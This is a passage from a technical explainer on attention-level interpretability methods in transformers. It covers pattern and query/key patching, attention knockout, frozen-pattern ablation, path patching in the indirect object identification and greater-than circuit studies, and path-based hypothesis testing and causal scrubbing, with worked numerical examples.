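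Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, give each of these patches its own predicted answer. They show a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, a strip of four panels. Each panel contains a shape with a letter inside, and the prompt asks for the letter in a named shape. In the example below, the strips contain the same shapes in different orders, and the positions and letters are made up for illustration:

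| Input | Question | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Which letter is in the star? | star, T | heart, P | circle, R | square, K |
| Source | Which letter is in the heart? | circle, A | square, B | star, C | heart, D |

On the base input, which asks for a star, the unpatched model answers T. Some of its heads match the requested shape against the image. Patching these heads' queries from the source input changes the request to a heart, so the model should find the heart in the base image and answer P. Patching only their keys for the image carries over the source layout, where the star is in panel 3, so the model should read the base letter in that panel and answer R. Patching both should direct the heads to panel 4, where the source image has its heart, and the model should answer K, the base letter there. An answer of D would mean that the patch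 had copied the source's letter. Each prediction held in more than 80% of cases.

A value patch is the counterpart to all of these. The weights stay at their base values, and the researcher replaces the content at one or more positions. For a single position s, the head's output at destination i changes by

Δoutputᵢ = Aᵢₛ W_O (v′ₛ − vₛ)

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) uses this formula to study sinks, positions that receive a large share of the attention from many destinations. It calls the value the "payload" and the weights the "routing". In the two-position example, the value term is 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4. The weight scales the effect of a value patch, so if a head gives a position a weight near zero, replacing the value there does almost nothing, however different the new value is.

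### Knocking out a connection

Attention knockout removes a connection between two positions and requires no source input. The researcher sets a head's score from one position to the other to a very large negative number. The softmax then gives that connection a weight of zero and raises the other weights so that the total is still one. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) combines knockout with the ablation of whole heads. Induction heads continue repeated sequences by attending to what followed the current word the last time it appeared. Ablating one removes everything it does, whereas knockout disables only the connections that make up this pattern.

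A formula in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) describes the same operation on weights that have already passed through the softmax. The paper applies it to weights that determine how much each layer reads from earlier layers, but the arithmetic is the same for attention. With mₛ = 0 for the connections to remove and mₛ = 1 for the rest, the new weights are

Ãₛ = mₛAₛ / Σₜ mₜAₜ

Knocking out the second position in the running example changes the weights from (0.2, 0.8) to (1, 0), and the output rises by 1.6, from −0.6 to 1. It rises both because the head has lost the second value and because it now takes five times as much of the first. Some researchers instead set the weight to zero after the softmax and don't renormalise. That gives weights of (0.2, 0) and an output of 0.2, which isolates the loss of the second value. But the weights now sum to only 0.2, so, like the patch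 to a single weight, this method also removes part of any constant that the values share.

A researcher can also weaken or strengthen a connection instead of removing it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), which studies cues in a prompt that bias a model's answer, adds log λ to the scores of the cue's tokens, which multiplies their weights by λ before the softmax rescales the row. With λ = 1/4 on the second position, the example weights change from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.5). As λ approaches zero, the result approaches a knockout. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) instead makes selected heads attend to a single position by setting its weight to one and all others to zero.

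In all these interventions, the researcher chooses the attention weights, while in a pattern patch they come from another run of the same model. A knockout, like ablation, can therefore reveal a connection that works the same way on both prompts, which a pattern patch misses. But a knockout may also produce a pattern that the head never has on ordinary text, especially when it removes a position that held most of the weight. Part of the fall in performance then comes from the unusual pattern rather than from the lost connection.

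### Freezing patterns

Freezing patterns is the reverse of patching them. The researcher changes something earlier in the model and holds the attention weights at the values they had without the change. Any effect must then travel through value vectors and the components within each position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) uses this in a "pattern-preserving ablation", which takes two runs:

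1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with one head's output replaced by zeros, and force every head to use its saved pattern.

In an ordinary ablation, removing a head's output also changes the queries and keys of later heads, and therefore their attention patterns. The frozen version holds those patterns fixed, so its score excludes the head's effect on where later heads attend. A head that matters only through this effect would therefore appear unimportant. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), the two kinds of ablation gave similar results, but that may not hold for heads that mainly affect other heads' patterns.

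In the running example, suppose an earlier change produces both the new weights and the new values. The head's output changes by 3.2 when the weights are free to respond, and by 0.4, the value term, when they are frozen. The difference of 2.8 is the pattern term plus the cross term, so subtracting a frozen result from an unfrozen one does not give the effect of a pattern patch, which is 1.4 here.

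Freezing also makes the model easier to analyse. With fixed attention weights, a head's output is a linear function of the residual stream, apart from layer normalisation. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which map how interpretable features influence one another on a single prompt, rely on this. Kamath and colleagues point out that these graphs do not show why the model attends to one word and not another, which on many prompts is the main thing to explain. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction, which shows that the model produced the name by attending to its earlier occurrence, but not why it attended there.

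Some researchers train a direction in activation space and replace only the component of a position's internal state along it, rather than the whole state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proves that such a patch can increase a later position's attention to the patched one, even where replacing the whole state leaves that attention unchanged. The effect would then come from a change in routing that the full replacement doesn't cause. The paper checks for this by running the patch again with frozen attention weights, which separates the paths through the weights from the paths through the values.

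### Finding the component that set the pattern

A pattern patch shows that a head's attention matters, but not which earlier components determined it. Path patching into the head's queries or keys can identify them. A large effect from path patching also confirms that the pattern matters, but a small effect is less informative because many components may contribute to the pattern. If ten earlier heads each supply a tenth of the query, patching any one may leave the pattern almost unchanged, even though patching all ten reverses it.

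The two methods can be combined in three steps:

1. Patch each head's pattern and select the heads for which the answer changes.
2. Take one of these heads as the receiver and path-patch earlier components into its queries, then into its keys.
3. Patch a sender that had a large effect, let everything after it respond, but hold the receiver's pattern at its base value. If the effect disappears, it depended on this pattern.

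In the running example, suppose that patching one sender into the receiver's query moves the weights from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.7, 0.3). The receiver's output rises by 1.0, to 0.4, whereas patching in the whole source pattern raises it by 1.4. The sender is clearly important for the pattern, but the remaining 0.4 of the 1.4 change is not the other senders' share, because the softmax makes the senders' effects depend on one another.

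Step 2 patches queries and keys separately, so it can miss a sender whose information the receiver needs in both. The four path patching runs described above can be adapted to test both together. In run 3, the researcher saves the receiver's attention pattern instead of its query, and in run 4 installs that pattern while leaving the values at their base state. The pattern is now the receiver, so the result includes the product of the query and key changes.

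If the value vectors at the two positions are equal, a sender can shift all of a head's attention from one to the other without affecting the logits. A researcher who wants to know what controls the attention can measure the attention weight directly. Nanda recommends such internal metrics for large models, where tracing a circuit to the output is hard.

Gandikota and colleagues apply the third step to queries. In their model, early heads identify which panel contains the requested shape, and later heads attend to that panel and read its letter. When they patched the early heads but held the later heads' queries at their base values, the model gave its original answer in 98.4% of cases. The early heads' influence on the answer therefore depended on how they changed the later heads' queries.

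### Aligned tokens, shared keys and fused code

A pattern refers to positions by number. If the source prompt has one more token before the word that matters, its pattern sends the head to the wrong word on the base prompt. Equal length is necessary for a direct transfer of the whole pattern, but it isn't enough. Nanda's example is "Eiffel Tower" and "Colosseum", which GPT-2 splits into four tokens each:

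| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | E | iff | el | Tower |
| Base | Co | los | se | um |

Activation patches suggested to Nanda that the model recognises the Eiffel Tower at "Tower" but the Colosseum already at "se". A source pattern focused on position 4 would then direct the head's attention to "um", one token after the base run computed the information. The safest prompts differ in a single token, so every other word stays in the same position. In the image experiment, the two prompts differ only in the name of the shape.

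Aligned positions also matter when patching queries. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. A query stored after this rotation still encodes its original position. Gandikota and colleagues patch queries after the rotation, which is safe because the query is at the same position in both runs.

Grouped-query attention complicates key and value patches. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the main model in the same study, has 32 query heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values. Four heads share each set, so overwriting a stored key would alter the attention patterns of all four. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recompute the scores of one head with the source keys and leave the stored keys untouched. TransformerLens gives every query head its own copy of the key and value matrices, as Wessel (2026) notes for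 Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*. Patches to patterns, queries and head outputs don't have this problem, because each query head has its own.

Finally, the software has to expose the attention weights. Fused attention code, such as FlashAttention, saves memory and time by computing the weighted average in small blocks and never storing the full pattern. Gandikota and colleagues switched to the "eager" implementation, which builds the full pattern for each head. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct has 1,152 heads in its language model. Storing all their patterns in 32-bit precision takes about 1.7 gigabytes for a prompt of 600 tokens and about 460 gigabytes for one of 10,000, so on long prompts a researcher has to save only selected heads or rows.

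Some interventions don't need the stored table. A head's queries and keys determine its pattern, so a researcher can patch the whole pattern by giving the fused code the source queries and keys with the base values. Knockout and scaling only require adding a term to the scores, which many fused implementations accept as a mask. Replacing a single weight after the softmax still requires computing at least the row that contains it.

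## Circuit tracing with path patching: indirect object identification and later cases

Wang and colleagues developed path patching while studying how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". They built such sentences by filling 15 templates with single-token names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The source inputs are the three-name sentences described earlier.

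A person could solve the task by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and answering with the other. To find out whether the model does something similar, the team used the four-run procedure and the backward search from the logits described above. In their notation, 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with layers and heads numbered from zero.

### The backward trace

The search began by measuring each head's direct effect on the logits at the last word. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads support "Mary", while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so those heads work against "Mary". Patching full head outputs would also have given a large score to an earlier head that only influences 9.9, but freezing the other heads prevents this.

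Path patching identified these heads but did not show what they do, so the team examined their attention patterns and weights. The three supporting heads attend to "Mary" with an average attention weight of 0.59. To test whether they copy names, the team took the residual stream at a name, passed it through a head's value and output matrices as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called these three the name mover heads. The two opposing heads, the negative name movers, attend to the same names but lower their logits. The team speculated that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

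The team next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Path patching with the name movers' queries at the last word as the receiver identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". The team named them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John". Patching the full output of 8.6 could have shown that the head matters, but not that it acts by changing where the name movers attend.

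The S-inhibition heads mostly attend from the last word to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. The team patched earlier heads into the S-inhibition heads' queries, keys and values separately, and the values mattered most. Four heads active at the second "John" had a clear effect through the values. Two of these, 0.1 and 3.0, attend to the first "John", and the team called them duplicate token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, are induction heads and attend to the word after the first "John", "went" in the example.

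Patching the S-inhibition heads' keys identified three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention is more diffuse. It also showed that heads 0.1 and 3.0, which help the right answer through the S-inhibition heads' values, hurt it through the keys. A full output patch would have combined these opposite effects into a single number.

An induction head can find "went" only if the activations there encode that "John" came just before it. In the last step, the researchers therefore used the induction heads' keys at "went" as the receiver and found heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend to the previous token. On sequences of random tokens, these two heads attended to the previous token more strongly than any others in the model. A full patch of 4.11 at "went" would also have changed the values there and the input of every other later component, so it could not have shown that the head acted through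 the induction heads' keys.

### Position signals and token signals

The S-inhibition heads could steer attention away from "John" with a token signal, which marks the name wherever it appears, or a position signal, which marks the place of the first "John" whatever name is there. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by altering the sentence. Replacing the names with random ones but keeping their positions preserves the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant. Starting the sentence with "When John and Mary" preserves the token signal but inverts the position signal. Making Mary the giver ("Mary gave a drink to") inverts both.

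The team then patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from each kind of sentence into the original one. The logit differences were:

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum describes them well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok

S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. S_tok is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for a random name and −1 for the inverted signal. The average error is about 7% of the unpatched logit difference. All six measured values lie above the formula's predictions, by 0.28 on average, so adding a constant would improve the fit. The position signal has more than twice the weight of the token signal, and inverting only the position signal makes the model prefer "John".

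To get these numbers, the team patched whole head outputs rather than single paths, because the name movers, negative heads and other late heads affect one another and path patching would have suppressed those interactions. The formula therefore covers every route from the S-inhibition heads to the answer. A separate measurement links it to the name movers, which attended to the first "John" and copied it when both signals were inverted.

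The same technique traced the position signal back to the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching these heads from sentences with an altered position signal caused at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching them from sentences that changed the repeated name but not its position caused less than 8% of that drop.

The team expected the signal to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John". A longer opening, which moved both by the same amount, left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56). *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which used a method that splits activations into interpretable features, gives a more specific account in which the signal records whether the repeated name first appears before or after "and". The experimenters replaced nearly everything in the prompt except this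 order, and patching the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" still kept 93% of the logit difference, measured against setting those outputs to zero. A test that changed only "and" to "alongside" ruled out a general code for position.

### Backup heads

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues knocked out the three they had found together, replacing their outputs with averages from the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the search in the damaged model for heads that act directly on the logits, they found that other heads had taken over the name movers' role. Even head 10.7, which normally works against "Mary", now slightly favoured it.

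The team kept eight of these as backup name movers, using a 2% cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, while the rest attend partly or mainly to "John". The name movers scored high in the original search because later heads were frozen and could not make up for their loss. An experimenter who relied only on knockouts could have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. The team suspected that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, had trained the model to compensate, though later work offers other explanations.

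Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the knockout, and the logit difference fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or 11%. Removing the three name movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The team also searched systematically for backups, which had first been discovered by accident. They ablated each head with and without the name movers in place, then ranked the heads by how much their effect grew when the name movers were missing. This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not expose the backups, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

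### Testing the 26 heads

The finished circuit has seven classes of heads:

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Word after the first "John" | First "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last word | Second "John" |
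| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last word | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last word | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last word | Varies |

Wang and colleagues count each head at each token position as a separate node, and the circuit contains 1.1% of these nodes. To test its faithfulness, they replaced the output of every node outside the circuit with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. The resulting logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. The test left the MLPs and all connections among the remaining heads intact, including connections that tracing had not found. It therefore supports the list of heads more strongly than the proposed connections between them.

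Faithfulness also turned out to be easy to achieve. A circuit half the size, without the backup heads, the negative heads and the three diffuse heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. The team therefore added a test of completeness. They removed the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the whole model M, and compared the average logit differences F:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

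If the circuit contains everything the model uses, this number should be small for every choice of K. It was small when K was random or a whole class of heads. But when the team built K one node at a time to make the number as large as possible, it reached 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. The sets found this way mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. In those cases, something outside the 26 heads must have a large influence on the answer, and the study did not identify it.

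If the explanation is right and the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added before the one about the gift, the mean logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The team concedes that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

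### Greater-than: MLPs as components

The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still calls this study the standard for manual circuit tracing, which it describes as labor-intensive. Later researchers kept the backward search but changed which components it covers.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) included the MLPs in its path patching, whereas the indirect object identification study had let them recompute. The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two digits above 32 make a sensible answer. The score is the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences. In the source input, the first year ends in 01. When patched with activations from this input, a component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 will raise the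 probability of years after 01, including wrong answers.

Patching each component's direct connection to the logits picked out MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1. An MLP can't read other positions, so some head has to bring the starting year to the last word. The team worked back through the MLPs and found seven heads that do this. In MLPs 8 to 10, path patching also separated the direct effect on the logits from the effect through later MLPs:

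| Component | Fall in score, direct path | Fall in score, through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

Patching each MLP's full output would have given only one number per MLP. The split suggests that MLP 8 mainly prepares information for the other MLPs. This agrees with a direct reading of the MLPs' outputs, in which MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the starting year and MLP 8 does not.

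The final test was stricter than the one for the name circuit. The real starting year reached the logits only through the listed paths, and everything else received the 01 input. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the original score. When the team swapped the inputs, giving the circuit the 01 input and everything else the real year, the score fell to −36.6%.

The circuit also works on some other prompts. On sentences of the form "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", it recovered 98.8% of the model's performance. On a list of rising years it recovered only 67.8%, and the team had to add another MLP and two heads to reach 90.3%. GPT-2 small also uses the circuit where it shouldn't, predicting years after 32 when given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17". The circuit therefore generalizes beyond the original template but falls short of an understanding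 of "greater than".

### Shared circuits for sequences

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. A typical prompt gives three people's birth months as February, March and April, and the model has to predict a fourth. The score is the logit of the next item in the sequence minus the logit of the last one shown. The source input has the same kind of items in random order.

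The team first removed heads and MLPs one at a time, as long as the circuit kept at least 80% of the model's score. They then used path patching to remove connections between the remaining components by the same rule. Whether a connection is kept depends on what the team has already removed, so a missing connection is weaker evidence of unimportance than a small score in the indirect object identification study, where the rest of the model was intact.

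Heads 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 appeared in all three circuits, and removing any one of them lowered the score by between 28% and 73%, depending on the task. Removing MLP 9 lowered it by over 90%. The edges run from 4.4 to 7.11 and from both to 9.1. The attention patterns suggest that 4.4 detects neighbouring members of a sequence, 7.11 passes this information to the last word, and 9.1 attends to the latest member and promotes the next one. Head 9.1 and MLP 9 also belong to the greater-than circuit. Sharing is limited, however, since the name circuit had negative scores on all three sequence tasks.

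In Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, the team found heads with similar attention patterns and large ablation effects. They ran only the first stage, in a single pass, so they identified components but not the connections between them.

### Reasoning in larger models

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) is the closest recent parallel to the original trace. Its prompts put a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, swap the contents of R and S, and ask what Box R contains. The source input assigns the objects to boxes at random. Oh and Demberg traced back from the logits in five stages, through queries and values in turn, and kept the 50, 50, 25, 10 and 10 heads with the largest effects, respectively.

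They then removed heads that contributed less than 1%. In a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, 38 of 672 heads remained. When they replaced the other heads with averages, these 38 answered 89% of new examples correctly, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of the same size. None of the heads from the fifth stage survived. A backward search can therefore keep adding heads that the circuit doesn't need, because each stage returns its strongest candidates even when they are weak.

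The cases so far each concern a single answer, but Nguyen and colleagues studied multi-step written proofs in five models from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-30B-A3B. At each step, the model has to choose a premise, decide whether to add another, and choose a rule. The team ranked heads by full output patching and used path patching only to draw connections between the top five heads for each role. For each decision, patching about 3% of the heads from the clean prompt into the corrupted one restored nearly all of the logit difference for choosing premises and rules, and 60–85% for deciding when to stop adding premises. The heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt are in earlier layers and usually had weaker effects, which the team attributes to several heads carrying the same information.

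Setting the most important heads for all three decisions to zero reduced accuracy on the synthetic proofs to nearly zero, while removing random heads did far less damage. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell, but by less. The team acknowledges that the zeros themselves may cause some of the damage, because they can push the model into states it never normally enters. These experiments support the choice of heads. The evidence for the connections comes from the total-effect version of path patching, so it shows dependence by any route, direct or indirect.

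### Choosing which heads keep full attention

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, used path patching to redesign a model. The compute that full attention needs grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a running memory of fixed size, so it needs less compute on long texts but is worse at retrieving exact details. The team wanted to convert most heads of Qwen3-1.7B to linear attention and keep full attention only where retrieval depends on it.

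To choose those heads, they gave the model long texts with a hidden number or code to find, and built source inputs by changing the answer. They scored each of the 448 heads in three steps:

1. Replace the head's output while later attention outputs stay frozen, and measure the direct effect on the answer.
2. Treat the heads with large effects as receivers and path-patch earlier heads into them. Repeat with the new heads as receivers until nothing more turns up, which took about two rounds.
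3. Take the larger of the head's two scores, and reduce it if the head matters in only some of the retrieval tests.

The calibration needed only eight pairs of prompts for each of five tests. On retrieval alone, 29 heads (6.5%) counted as critical and 407 as replaceable, and many layers contained both kinds. For the final ranking, the team combined the retrieval scores with scores for general ability. They then kept full attention in a quarter of the heads, trained the converted models in the same way, and compared several methods of choosing that quarter:

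| Heads that keep full attention | Retrieval accuracy, 16,000–32,000 tokens | Retrieval accuracy, 64,000–256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same fixed share in every layer | 85.6% | 62.6% |
| Random across the model | 59.4% | 33.0% |
| Highest scores within each layer | 91.1% | 65.2% |
| Highest scores across the model | 98.7% | 81.7% |

This test is unusually practical because a poor ranking would have produced a worse model. But it compares the combined score with arbitrary choices, so it does not measure how much path patching added to the direct effects. When the team kept full attention in only one head in eight, choosing heads by score alone gave 58.1% on the longest texts. Requiring at least one full-attention head in every layer raised this to 81.0%.

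### Where the researcher's judgement enters

At its best, the backward trace produces a chain that can be followed from word to word. In the indirect object identification circuit, each link specifies a sender, a receiver, a position, and whether the information enters through queries, keys or values. Experimenters can test each of these separately. But the chain describes only one family of prompts, and at each step the researcher decides where to look.

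Wang and colleagues did not trace the name movers' keys, because they judged that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much information about the task. In Nanda's account of the same circuit, described earlier, those keys do play a role. Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs aside. Knocking out any one MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them together made the model unable to do the task, so the attention heads are only part of the explanation.

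The choice of cut-off, such as a 2% effect, the top 50 heads or 80% of the original score, also affects which heads are included in the circuit. Lan and colleagues found several slightly different circuits that performed about equally well on the same task. The most important heads usually appeared in all of them, so conclusions about those heads are safer than conclusions about the circuit's exact boundary.

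Labels such as "name mover" go beyond the patching results, and they may not carry over to another model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads acting directly on the logits, but not all of them attended to the names.

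## Testing a whole set of paths on natural text: the induction experiment

In a backward trace, the researcher patches a connection that may matter and looks for a change in the answer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead begin with a hypothesis that lists every path a behaviour depends on. They give the source input to all the other paths and check that the output stays the same. If it changes, the list is incomplete.

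A list of paths alone is too vague to test. A hypothesis in this format also specifies how to divide the model into components, which pairs of base and source inputs to use, and how to measure the difference between two outputs. The choice of inputs is part of the claim, because a component can do one job on template sentences and another on ordinary text. The main experiment uses ordinary web text.

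### A separate input for every path

Their running example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input:

A(x) = f₀(x) + x

G(x) = f₁(A(x)) + A(x)

Suppose a researcher suspects that f₁ makes no use of what f₀ wrote. Replacing f₀'s output everywhere would not test this, because that output also goes straight to the end of the network. Treeify, the team's procedure for giving each path its own copy of the input, separates the two uses. Wherever several later parts read the same value, it duplicates everything that produced that value:

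G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

| Copy | Path it feeds |
|---|---|
| x₀ | Input straight to output |
| x₁ | Input through f₀ to output |
| x₂ | Input through f₁ to output |
| x₃ | Input through f₀, then f₁, to output |

When all four inputs are the same, this is the original network. To test whether f₁ ignores f₀, the researcher sets x₃ to the source input s and the other three inputs to the base input b, which gives f₁(f₀(s) + b) + f₀(b) + b. If f₁ does ignore f₀, the result equals G(b) for every pair of inputs s and b.

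When a hypothesis leaves out several paths, all of them receive the same source input. Suppose three components compute the same function f and a later one averages their outputs. With one shared source s, the average is f(s), which the model could produce on real text, whereas three different sources give a mixture it might never produce. Sharing also lets two paths that cancel each other count as unimportant together. If f₀(x) is roughly −x, then f₀(x₁) + x₀ stays near zero whenever x₀ and x₁ are the same input, although patching either path alone would change the output. Sharing also saves computation, because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth and a shared source lets the software compute each repeated term once.

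### Average unexplained effect

Let G_H(b, s) be the output when the listed paths receive b and all the others receive s, and let δ measure the difference between two outputs. Averaging over all pairs gives three quantities:

average unexplained effect (AUE) = mean of δ(G(b), G_H(b, s))

average total effect (ATE) = mean of δ(G(b), G(s))

proportion explained = 1 − AUE / ATE

The total effect is the effect left unexplained by a hypothesis that lists no paths. A hypothesis that lists every path explains 100% by definition, so a high score is informative only if the list is short. The score falls below zero when patching the paths that the hypothesis treats as unimportant changes the output more than replacing the whole input does.

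On web text, the team measured the loss at each token, which is low when the model gave the actual next token a high probability. δ is the absolute difference between the patched and unpatched loss, so paths that only shift probability among the wrong tokens don't count. However, if a model is usually right and very confident, its loss on an unrelated source input is very large, and dividing by such a large number makes even a poor hypothesis look nearly perfect.

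### The textbook account of induction

The team applied the method to a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They tested it on the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 texts that were not in its training data.

In the textbook account, induction uses a previous-token head and an induction head, the same two kinds of head as in the indirect object identification circuit. If "Newport Folk Festival" appears in an article and "Newport" appears again later, the previous-token head has marked "Folk" as following "Newport", so the induction head attends to "Folk" and copies it to the output. This model's attention patterns suggested that 0.0 was the previous-token head and that 1.5 and 1.6 were the induction heads.

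The account implies that only three paths into the induction heads matter. The heads' values at "Folk" should depend only on the token there, read directly from the residual stream. Their queries at the second "Newport" should depend only on the token there, and their keys at "Folk" only on what head 0.0 wrote. The team defined 0% as the result of running both induction heads entirely on the source text, while everything else in the model keeps its real input. The percentages therefore measure how much of these two heads' contribution the paths explain.

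Tested separately, the claim about values explained 64.1%, the claim about queries 48.7% and the claim about keys about 53%. All three together explained 28.2%. The team then added paths in three stages:

| Paths in the hypothesis | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Textbook account | 28.2% |
| Also the current token (for keys, the previous one) through any layer 0 head | 48.6% |
| Also a window of three tokens for queries and keys | 55.2% |
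| Also the token at each position into the keys of head 1.5 | 73.5% |

Several heads in layer 0 attend partly to the token they are on, so their output is close to a fixed transformation of that token. The induction heads could have learned to read this output along with the token itself. The first addition allowed for this, which raised the score to 86.2% for values and 72.6% for queries, but only to 55.8% for keys.

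The keys evidently needed information from further back. The shortest window that worked well was three tokens. Head 0.6, for example, attends to several recent tokens, which would let an induction head match a phrase instead of a single word. In larger models, even phrase matching may be too simple an explanation. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) compared a set of copying heads with a rule that picks the earlier occurrence preceded by the longest run of matching tokens. The rule and the heads selected the same occurrence only about half the time. In about a tenth of cases, the two differed and the heads were right. The occurrence the heads selected in those cases usually had no matching token before it.

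### A second behaviour in head 1.5

To find out what the hypothesis still left unexplained, the team examined the errors token by token. They fixed one text as the base input, sampled many source texts, and averaged the signed change in loss at each token, a method they call path patching attribution.

One text was an article about the musician Jon Batiste. When the paths through head 1.5 that the hypothesis left out were given source text, loss rose on repeated tokens such as "Bat" and "Newport". Loss fell on "Jazz" in "Newport Jazz Festival", because the original model had predicted "Folk" and the patched model was worse at induction. An average of signed changes would have let this decrease offset the increases elsewhere, but the AUE counts both as unexplained.

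The team proposed that head 1.5, besides doing induction, attends to earlier tokens that tend to recur, whatever came before them, and makes the model more likely to predict them again. They call this parroting. It requires the head's key to contain the token at its own position, whereas in the textbook account of induction the key contains only the previous token. Adding the paths that carry a position's own token into the key raised the score by 18.3 points, the largest gain after the first stage.

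Results for the three-token hypothesis on narrower sets of tokens support this. Dividing the published effects by their baselines gives 76% explained where induction is helpful and 46% where copying any earlier token is helpful. The same calculation gives 44% for the full dataset, not the reported 55.2%, so the baselines evidently differ and only the comparison between subsets is reliable. The attention patterns also show the head attending back to names such as "Brazil" and "UFC" regardless of context. However, the new paths would matter for any behaviour that depends on the token at the attended position. The gain from adding them shows that head 1.5 uses this information, but the explanation of how it does so comes from the other evidence. Even in a model with 16 heads, more than a quarter of the effect remained unexplained.

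### Causal scrubbing

A path hypothesis specifies where information flows but not what the information is. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests both. The researcher assigns a feature to each important component, and the test may replace a component's activation with its activation on any other input that has the same value of that feature. For example, if a component is supposed to check whether the first number exceeds 3, its activations on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should be interchangeable. Parts that are unimportant under the hypothesis can take their values from any input. The algorithm works back from the output and makes all these replacements at once. If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should stay the same.

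Path patching is the simpler case in which the researcher assigns no features. Each test needs two inputs, while tests of one hypothesis about a small model that checks whether parentheses balance combined up to 51. In that study, more specific versions of the hypothesis recovered less of the model's performance. Two versions that each covered part of the mechanism recovered 88% and 84%, and the version that combined them recovered 72%.

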